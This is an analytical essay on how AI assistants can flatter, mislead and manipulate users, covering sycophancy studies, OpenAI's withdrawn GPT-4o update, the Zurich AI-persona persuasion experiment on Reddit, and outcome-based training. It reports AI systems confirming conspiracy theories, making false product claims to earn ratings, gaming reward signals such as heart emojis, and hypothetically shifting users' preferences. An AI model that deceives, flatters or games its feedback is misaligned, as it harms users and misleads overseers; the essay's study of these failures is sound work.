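People tell chatbots a great deal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, well above their scores for feeling understood by the chatbot or relying on it. Those who discussed emotional matters grew more open as the weeks passed. A companion may therefore be the first to receive a complaint that a resident would be too embarrassed to make to a nurse. If it passed the complaint on with her permission, it would make this step more reliable. If it only sympathised, she might feel that she had now told someone, and staff would hear nothing. (AI can also produce reports of experiences that nobody had, which is a separate problem.)

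Developers receive a different kind of report when users rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with what had happened in the conversations. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They also looked for signs that this had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

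Such signs were rare. Of the 1.5 million conversations with Claude that the researchers studied, about 720 (0.048%) showed a user adopting a false belief and acting on it, and about 270 (0.018%) showed a user taking an action that did not reflect their own values. At the same rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of the first kind and 18,000 of the second each day. The researchers found no conversations in which a user had clearly taken on a moral judgement that was not their own. They warn against concluding that this never happens, because they could recognise it only if the user recognised it too.

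In one group of about 50 conversations, users accepted elaborate conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed. Some acted on them by ending relationships, sending angry messages or cancelling subscriptions. Some lost money or became isolated, yet most still held the belief and several thanked the assistant. In another group of about 50, users sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. Language models sorted and summarised these conversations, and the researchers found that the summaries did not always match the originals perfectly.

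Users' ratings reflected the harm they had noticed. Approval was above average even where users had acted on false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values and often said they regretted it. A user who approves of advice and loses a friend over it days later is unlikely to go back and change the rating. The researchers could see regret only within the same conversation, so their data overrepresent quick regret.

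### The response

Even when people know what an assistant is like, they may not choose a better one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without telling them which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but they more often said that it understood them best.

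These participants had exchanged only three messages with each assistant, so they chose before any consequences could arise. Over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enthusiasm for the warm versions faded, so a developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people enjoy such a chatbot in the long run. But participants who had used the warm versions were still more interested in having an AI companion afterwards.

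Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits that could help people respond better. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same question can treat this as a sign to stop. People can also wait a fixed time and check with one independent source before acting on advice with serious consequences. A user who waits until the next morning to send a drafted message to an estranged brother may regret the message before sending it. These proposals still need testing, and they work best for people who already suspect something is wrong.

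Developers can also respond to harm by changing a model when ratings fall, and a care home can change its rules when residents complain. Both responses depend on people noticing the harm, recognizing its cause and reporting it. If residents feel soothed, blame their age for whatever loneliness remains and tell only their AI companion about it, even a manager who reads every complaint will have nothing to respond to.

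### Which consequences correct people?

The studies suggest that people learn most easily from consequences that come quickly, that affect them personally and that they can trace to the AI.

| Consequence | When it appears | Who bears it | Can the user trace it to the AI? | What researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drafted message feels false | Often at once | User and recipient | Easily | Many users regretted it |
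| A chatbot's charm wears off | Over weeks | User | Easily | Users rated it less engaging |
| Acting on a false belief causes losses | Varies | User and others | Only by doubting the belief | Most kept the belief |
| Other people seem less satisfying | Over weeks | User, friends and family | Hardly | A difference between groups |
| A quarrel goes unrepaired | Varies | Often the other person | Hardly | Less willingness to make amends |

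The evidence for this pattern is limited. Sharma and colleagues could hardly have found slow regret, so its absence from their data is little evidence of how common it is. No trial varied only how quickly or how clearly consequences arrived. Only the Therabot trial followed people for longer than four weeks, and it mainly measured their symptoms, so the trials can't show whether people eventually notice what they missed in the first month. The main trials of general-purpose chatbots also used models from 2024.

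The cases of false belief are the most revealing because some users suffered severe losses themselves, and apparently even swift, personal harm was not enough to correct the belief. A person who believes that colleagues are plotting against them can blame the plotters for losing their job, so the harm seems to confirm the belief that caused it. By contrast, someone who has sent a message that sounds nothing like them can easily see what went wrong. Being able to trace a consequence to its cause may therefore matter more than how soon it arrives.

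Traceability would also help explain why personal advice is riskier than technical help. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. They point out that personal decisions involve people's values far more. But a programmer who follows bad advice also usually finds out when the program fails and can see which line caused the failure, while someone who misjudges a sister gets no such clear signal.

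When the harm falls on someone else, the user may have no bad experience to trace back to the AI. A man who decides not to apologise may feel relieved, and his relief accurately reflects his own experience. But his decision harms his friend, who may never learn that an assistant had a part in it. The same is true of the daughter when the companion reassures her about her visits.

A trial could test whether people miss slow consequences because they forget where the advice came from. Researchers could contact users three months after a conversation, remind a random half of them what the assistant had advised, and ask everyone how things turned out and whether they would seek such advice again. If the reminder changed people's answers, they had experienced the consequences without connecting them to the advice. For advice about other people, the researchers would also need to ask the friend,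 the partner or the mother, with everyone's consent. The care home could do something similar on a small scale by sending the daughter a monthly record of her visits next to her mother's sleep and weight, and a few sentences in her mother's own words.

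## Can AI fabricate or drown out the testimony of affected people?

A few sentences in the mother's own words help the daughter only if they really come from her mother. Testimony is easier to fake than experience. If an AI companion makes a resident lonelier, her loneliness is real, but a complaint about loneliness can be written without anyone having been lonely. An invented complaint has no event or feeling behind it, so it would read the same however well the residents were doing.

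People have always been able to lie about their lives, but someone had to write each false account. A language model can write a thousand and tailor each one to its reader. This also makes it harder to check testimony by comparing witnesses. The inquiry in Jamaica tested James Williams's story by questioning other apprentices, but on an anonymous website the same person can invent both the story and the witnesses who support it.

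### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they replied to 1,061 posts, choosing one of three methods at random for each. In the generic method, language models saw only the post. In the personalised method, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the software produced 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament,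 and an account posted the winner at least ten minutes after the original post.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. Their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), said the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes another account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

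404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces in full an AI-written comment in the voice of a man abused by an adult at 15. The supposed man wrote that he was not especially traumatised and that women generally suffer more from sexual violence. A reader who wanted to know how such abuse affects boys could have taken this invented account as evidence.

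Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity, 64.7% claimed authority from personal experience, and 74.8% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research reports. The AI accounts relied more on outside sources and less on experience than human commenters on the forum did.

### How persuasive were the accounts?

According to the draft, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the model trained on past successes, and 3% of human comments.

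These numbers need caution, because the researchers never published the study. They left out posts that users later deleted, so only 478 of the 1,061 posts remained and the margins of error were wide (13% to 25% for the personalised comments). Each AI comment had also been chosen as the best of 16 candidates before anyone saw it, while the human average includes careless remarks. Still, the personalised comments did better than about 99% of individual regular users.

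The experiment also can't show that invented experiences made the comments persuasive, because the researchers didn't compare comments with and without them. Personal details about the reader seem to have added little, since the generic comments were almost as persuasive.

The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Both may be true, since a platform can look for patterns across accounts that a reader of a single comment can't see.

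### Objections to the experiment

The forum banned undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who had not consented. They also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

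The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that this advice was not binding. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and opposed suppressing the results. The researchers later decided not to publish.

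In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research without prior consent can be acceptable if no other method would answer the question and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. She says researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thinks the Zurich team also needed the moderators' permission, just as it would need a school's permission to study pupils. She also thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this.

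### Simulated members of real groups

The Zurich accounts concealed that they were AI, but some researchers and companies openly use language models to answer surveys in place of people, which is cheaper. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the practice grew quickly after Argyle and colleagues found that models given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys.

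In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked whether the answers a model gives as a member of a group resemble what members say about themselves or what outsiders imagine they would say. They collected both kinds of answer from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities, and compared them with answers from four models available in 2023. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision and were asked what life is like for such a person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in the same role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

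The researchers think this happens because online text seldom states who wrote it. Text that mentions "a blind person" may well come from a sighted writer, so a model that learns from it learns partly what sighted people think. Training also rewards likely answers, which flattens the differences within a group. Replacing identity labels with names that suggest an identity, and adjusting the model to vary its answers more, reduced these problems but did not remove them. The misportrayal did not appear in simpler tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

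Later work still finds that simulations flatten the range of people's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) discusses 19 studies by Peng and colleagues that used "digital twins", models given detailed information about particular people. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's did. The correlation between a twin's answers and its own human's averaged about 0.2, which means the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated respondents clustered around the middle of the scale and expressed much less distrust of the health care system than real people did.

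Simulated answers can match the real average and still miss the people who are doing badly. Suppose that 36 of a care home's 40 residents rate their week at 8 out of 10 and four lonely residents rate theirs at 2. The average is 7.4. Forty simulated residents who all answer 7 or 8 could produce the same average, but the results wouldn't show the four people who most needed attention. A manager might reasonably use a simulation to find confusing questions before a survey, but it can't replace the residents' answers. Wang and colleagues also accept some use of simulation where taking part would expose people to distressing material.

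### Real accounts that lose their detail

AI can also alter the testimony of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports that when researchers asked several models to improve people's social media posts on contested subjects, the models changed the positions the posts expressed, even when told to preserve the meaning. Different models often pushed in the same direction, for example in favour of gun control and against the death penalty.

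If something similar happens to complaints, ten relatives who ask an assistant to polish their letters may send ten similar letters. A reader could mistake the shared wording for independent agreement or an organised campaign. The letters may also lose details that only one relative knew, such as the smell in a particular corridor.

Summaries remove personal experience more directly. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers 10,000 questions from advice and support forums, three times each. The tool searches Reddit's discussions and writes a single reply. Its answers were more likely to include formal comments and less likely to include comments full of personal experience.

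Search Engine Journal's *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* reports that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments quoted in Reddit's AI search answers, but only 0.06% of the text the tool wrote around them. The quotations stay in the first person and link to their sources, so readers can still find the original comments. Reddit's users also gave fewer votes to comments about personal experience, which partly explains the tool's preference for other comments. Still, readers learn much less from a summary such as "moving a parent into care can be hard at first" than from one woman's account of her first month.

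### Complaints that stay in a chat

If care home residents tell only their AI companion that nobody answers the bell at night, the home's complaints book stays empty. An inspector who later reads the book can't tell from it how many complaints went to the companion instead.

Residents also lose the chance to learn that others have the same problem. Carmita Wood and the women who met to discuss her case discovered that they shared a problem, and then named it. If twelve residents each tell a companion about the bell in private, each may think she is the only one, or that she is being impatient. The supplier could tell the home that several residents had raised the same problem, without naming them. But in a small home even that might identify someone, so residents should decide beforehand what the companion may pass on.

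### When people stop believing accounts

After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). One reader commented below the article that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI accounts became common.

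That reaction is partly reasonable. Suppose that half of all care homes are bad, and that 60% of bad homes and 5% of good ones attract at least one complaint online. A home with a complaint then has a 92% chance of being bad. Now suppose that someone posts invented complaints about half of all homes, chosen at random, and nobody can tell them from real ones. The chance falls to 60%, although the real complaints haven't changed.

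The fall benefits anyone who would rather not answer a true complaint. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". A manager who receives a fluent letter from a resident with little schooling can say that a chatbot must have made it up. But even if the resident did use a chatbot to write the letter, the complaint about the bell may still be true.

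### How AI can help people testify

The same resident may have been unable to write a letter before using AI. A woman who speaks only Punjabi in a home where all the staff speak English can use a translation tool to tell them that her medicine makes her dizzy. A man whose speech is slow after a stroke can dictate fragments and have software arrange them into sentences. AI shapes both reports, but they still depend on what the person went through, and refusing them would silence people whom staff already found hard to understand.

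To guard against the kind of shift OII describes, the home could keep the original recording or notes with the finished version. The tool could also translate the English back into Punjabi so the woman can correct it. For anything serious, a human interpreter should check the result as well.

AI can also help groups deliberate by sorting hundreds of written comments by subject, or by drafting a joint statement that members criticise and revise. Someone who would never interrupt a confident neighbour in a meeting may be willing to type an objection. But a statement that everybody can accept may leave out what only one person experienced, so a residents' group could attach individual accounts and any objections to its statement.

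### Protecting the origin of testimony

Labelling AI text is the simplest safeguard, but readers can overlook labels. In a German experiment using a short text about nutrition, only about 42% of those who read the version labelled as AI-generated reported that it had mentioned a source at all (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). People who want to deceive also wouldn't add a label. Other safeguards check where testimony comes from, but each has drawbacks.

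| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves open | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified participation | A real person with a connection to the matter gave the account | Whether the account is true, and who chose the words | People without documents, and those who fear punishment if identified |
| Meetings in person | Speakers exist and can answer questions | Whether AI shaped their views beforehand | People who are ill, live far away, care for others or fear the people in the room |
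| Random selection | Nobody gains influence by sending more accounts | Whether those selected speak freely | People missing from the list, and small groups that the draw misses |
| Records made before a dispute | Nobody wrote the account to win the argument | Whether the record was accurate in the first place | People who kept no records or had no words for the harm |

Verification would have stopped the Zurich accounts, but it could also have kept away real survivors of abuse who will speak only anonymously. An independent advocate could confirm that a complaint comes from a resident without telling the home which one. This works only if residents trust the advocate and the home has enough residents that staff can't easily work out who complained.

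Random selection is the best protection against flooding, because a thousand invented letters don't change who is selected. But it can easily miss a minority. If four of a home's 40 residents are lonely and staff interview eight chosen at random, there is a 39% chance that they will miss all four. The home should therefore also let anyone come forward. With only 40 residents, staff could simply visit everyone.

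A model can fake two years of diary entries in an afternoon, so someone trustworthy needs to keep the early records. If the mother records a few sentences each month and the advocate stores them with the date, nobody can later produce a different history for her. Official notes made at the time are less reliable when the people being criticized wrote them, as when staff recorded that a crying woman was "settling in".

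No safeguard should stop a care home from investigating a complaint of unknown origin. If an unsigned note says that nobody answers the bell after midnight, the manager can spend a night in the corridor and listen, without knowing who wrote the note or whether a chatbot helped.

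## Can AI be trained on how things turned out instead of on approval?

A manager who spends a night in the corridor learns whether anyone answers the bell, no matter how satisfied the families say they are. Developers usually train AI on something closer to the families' opinion, by asking people which of two answers from an assistant they prefer, mostly before anyone has acted on either. Some researchers would rather ask people later, when they can see what the advice led to.

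### How ratings train a model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A preference model learns from these choices to score answers, and its scores serve as the reward. Under the usual formula, raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3.

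Someone who asks an assistant which television to buy, or whether to forgive a brother, has to guess how the advice will turn out before rating it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it is likely to end. But the assistant's answer influences what they imagine, so the assistant can get a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound more promising.

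### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users can give high ratings to conversations that may distort their judgement, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude.

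Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence that the training had worked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to get approval.

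OpenAI recognised the problem during two days of monitoring usage and feedback after the release. User feedback thus helped expose a fault that it had probably helped cause. The fault was also sudden and visible in the model's replies. A gradual change, or one whose harm appeared only in users' families, might have lasted much longer.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked it. These steps should catch more bad replies, but none involves finding out what happened to people who followed a model's advice.

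### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a way to include the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and it would be unethical to let people come to harm for the sake of training data. The researchers therefore simulate what happens next, in four steps:

1. A chatbot advises a customer.
2. The customer decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates the outcome of that decision.
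4. The customer rates the chatbot after seeing the outcome.

For training, a language model also played the customer. It compared the service at two shops and chose the better one. The researchers collected 11,000 such choices for each kind of advice. When they gave ten of these comparisons to people, the model's choice matched the majority's every time.

The method depends on distinguishing foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. Hindsight value is the benefit the simulating model estimates from its own information about the world, so a false promise raises only foresight value.

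In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the list of features. The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the television they buy lacks 8K. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price paid.

| Choice | Price | Resolution on the list | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
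| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438/1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice. The customer believed it and bought B, expecting a utility of 1, so the foresight value was 1. If B lacks 8K, its hindsight value is −1. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

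### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, as the shop's chatbot. The table gives the results for one training method, with customer satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When customers rated the chatbot | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
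| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the AI was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made the advice useful on average, though its score was still far from the maximum of 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when a newer model advised on restaurants and online courses. Training that model on shopping alone also raised its average accuracy score in tests for invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but barely improved a measure of sycophancy.

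They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second trained with hindsight. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second, and average utility was −0.16 and 0.43.

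This is good evidence that an immediate rating can miss a false claim that a later one catches. But the participants didn't take a television home, and most finished in about five minutes. The researchers also told them what to look for, which gave them a clear standard that the chatbot could not change, and people seeking advice about a marriage or a mother seldom have one.

Even in the shop, some bad advice still looked good in hindsight. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, the racks worked as promised, and the purchase had a utility of 0.81. As with Dewey's untried arrangements, somebody who sees only the outcome of their own choice can't tell that a better option was available.

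### When the AI imagines the outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot's own model can supply the outcomes that correct the chatbot because the simulation doesn't include the conversation. The model simulates what would follow from buying television B, and the result is the same whether the chatbot praised B or warned against it. The chatbot therefore can't earn a better rating by overselling B. The own-model row of the table supports this argument, since an inaccurate simulator still did nearly as well as the larger one.

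However, the simulator can be wrong about the decision itself. Suppose a supplier trains the care home's companion this way, but the simulator has learned from brochures that residents with few visitors become self-reliant and content. Whenever a simulated daughter decides to visit less, her simulated mother thrives. The ratings rise, and the companion learns to recommend fewer visits. This is bad advice, even though the training didn't reward the companion for exaggerating.

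So the outcome is independent of what the companion told the daughter, but not causally independent of the AI, because an AI produced it. If the companion and the simulator share a mistaken idea of old age, simulated experience will confirm the mistake. The shop had a written list of features to limit such errors, but nobody can write a list of how a particular mother will feel in March. Developers could even lose the outcome's independence from what the companion said if they trained the simulator on the same ratings, because rosier simulations would then earn higher scores.

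### When the person's preferences change

Liang and colleagues treat a customer's preferences as fixed. The customer wants 8K resolution before the conversation, during it and after the television arrives. Hindsight can therefore show that the chatbot gave bad advice about how to get what the customer wants, but not that the customer has come to want the wrong thing.

Suppose the daughter follows the companion's advice and later learns that her mother cries on Sundays. If she still cares about that as much as she did, she will rate the advice poorly. If two years with the companion have taught her that her independence is worth her mother's tears, she may see the same outcome and rate the advice highly. A prediction written down beforehand, as Dewey's method suggests, would show that her standard had changed, but not which standard was better.

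Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary models of reinforcement learning score every result with one reward function, but in their model the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI can alter.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob would score the first exposure at −100. As a believer, he would sincerely approve of being shown the theories and score each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total will convert him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the first exposure also scores +100, and the total is positive after just one exposure.

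Delayed ratings from real people would resemble the second case, because the AI has already influenced the people who give them. A longer delay can therefore make the problem worse by giving slow influence time to raise the ratings. But it can also help with problems such as clickbait, which attracts attention today but reduces users' trust in a site later. This is one reason YouTube explored optimising over longer periods.

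Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Five of them show the difficulty:

| Preferences that judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores every objection they had before the change |
| Those they had at the start | Can hold them to a view they would have outgrown |
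| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping them to think better than they would have alone |
| All those they could come to have | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

The last rule permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. It would allow a companion to help the daughter find a quicker route to the home, if no version of her would object. It would probably rule out persuading her that visits matter less, because her earlier self would object. But it might also stop a good therapist from talking a patient out of a harmful belief, if the patient would object beforehand.

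None of the eight rules avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without settling which version of a person should decide. But applying these rules requires knowing how people's judgements change after they act on advice.

### Collecting later ratings from real people

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation twice, first straight afterwards and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. They cite Dewey's distinction between a first judgement and reflection on the consequences.

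Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 conversations, falling in 32 of them. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy was no longer in force.

The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities tested (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for five tests. More than two thirds of the conversations the extension captured were about homework, and 44 hours is too short to judge most personal advice. One participant said the repeated questions had made her warier of the chatbot's praise, so some later ratings may reflect the questions as much as the outcomes. The researchers used the ratings to study people and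 did not train a model on them.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) tests AI agents on weeks of replayed events whose outcomes are already known. After each simulated day, the agent's memory is updated with a record of its commitments, what happened, and figures such as its number of false alarms. In another version, three agents start together, and each day the researchers accept only the commitments of the one with the best results so far. Both versions suit tasks where events soon show who was right, such as warning of a flood. No comparable event settles whether a resident had a good year.

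Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They suggest asking consenting users about regret and progress towards their goals, days or weeks after a conversation. They also describe two faster substitutes. Developers could reward features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's view, or train a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will end. Somebody would still have to check both substitutes against real outcomes. The paper is a proposal and reports no trained model.

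### Delay and attribution

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A follow-up six months after a conversation would have been about a version two or three updates behind the current one. OpenAI would then be correcting one model with evidence about another, though the lessons might still apply.

Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to a person's true utility as hindsight covers a longer period, if the person's preferences stay the same. The period needed depends on how much the distant future matters. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, the months after the first year make up 28% of the total weight, and those after the second year 8%. A daughter deciding about a mother with three years to live might not discount the later months at all.

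Even a perfect measure of well-being would not show which advice had changed it. In a month, someone may exchange hundreds of messages with an assistant and also change jobs or catch flu. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat an email related to a chatbot conversation as a reason to ask for another rating, and stress that it doesn't prove the chatbot caused anything. Luettgau and colleagues found no average change in well-being among people who mostly followed a model's advice, so the effects developers are looking for may also be small.

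A company could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and compare the groups' outcomes three months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,300 people in each group. A large company could manage that for a few versions a year, but not for every reply. Long-term outcomes therefore look more useful for choosing between finished models than for scoring individual answers. However, a model that fails such a test may already have advised millions of people.

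### Privacy and choice

To learn how advice turned out, a company has to collect information about its users' lives. The browser extension keeps people's browsing history on their own computer and shares the part between a conversation and a later event only with their permission, but it has to read the email they open to detect when to request that permission. Ashton Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible and only from people who opt in. However, those people may differ from everyone else, and users who felt harmed may have already left the service.

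The advice may also affect someone other than the person who asked for it. The daughter can agree to a survey about her visits, but she can't consent on her mother's behalf to a company tracking her mother's sleep. If the company asks only the daughter, it learns whether the advice suited her but not how it affected her mother.

Users may also resent an assistant that claims to know what is good for them. Ashton Anderson and colleagues would let people choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would explain its objections, and users could overrule it. This protects their freedom, but an assistant may already have shaped the preferences that guide their choice. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants preferred to continue with the assistant that agreed with them.

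### When the measure becomes the target

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot partly on a convenient sign of satisfaction, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose it in part because new users who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received them 28% more often than the ordinary one, and its tone became bubblier. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began closing conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell too.

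Meta's researchers treated continued use as a sign of long-term satisfaction, but a count of active users can't distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

A real welfare score would be better than hearts, but an AI could learn to raise that too. Suppose the supplier trains the care home's companion on residents' monthly ratings of their lives. The companion might learn to be especially cheerful on survey day, or to remind residents how much worse other people have it until they rate a lonely week an 8. Ashton Anderson and colleagues recommend several separate targets, with limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. This makes gaming harder, but developers still have to define manipulation well enough to measure it.

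The supplier could also keep some evidence out of training. If residents' ratings rise but an independent advocate who visits them sees no improvement, the companion may have learned to influence the ratings. OpenAI had a similar warning in April 2025, when its expert testers felt that something was off even though users' ratings looked good. The advocate's findings would help only if the supplier let them override the ratings and never used the findings as a training target.
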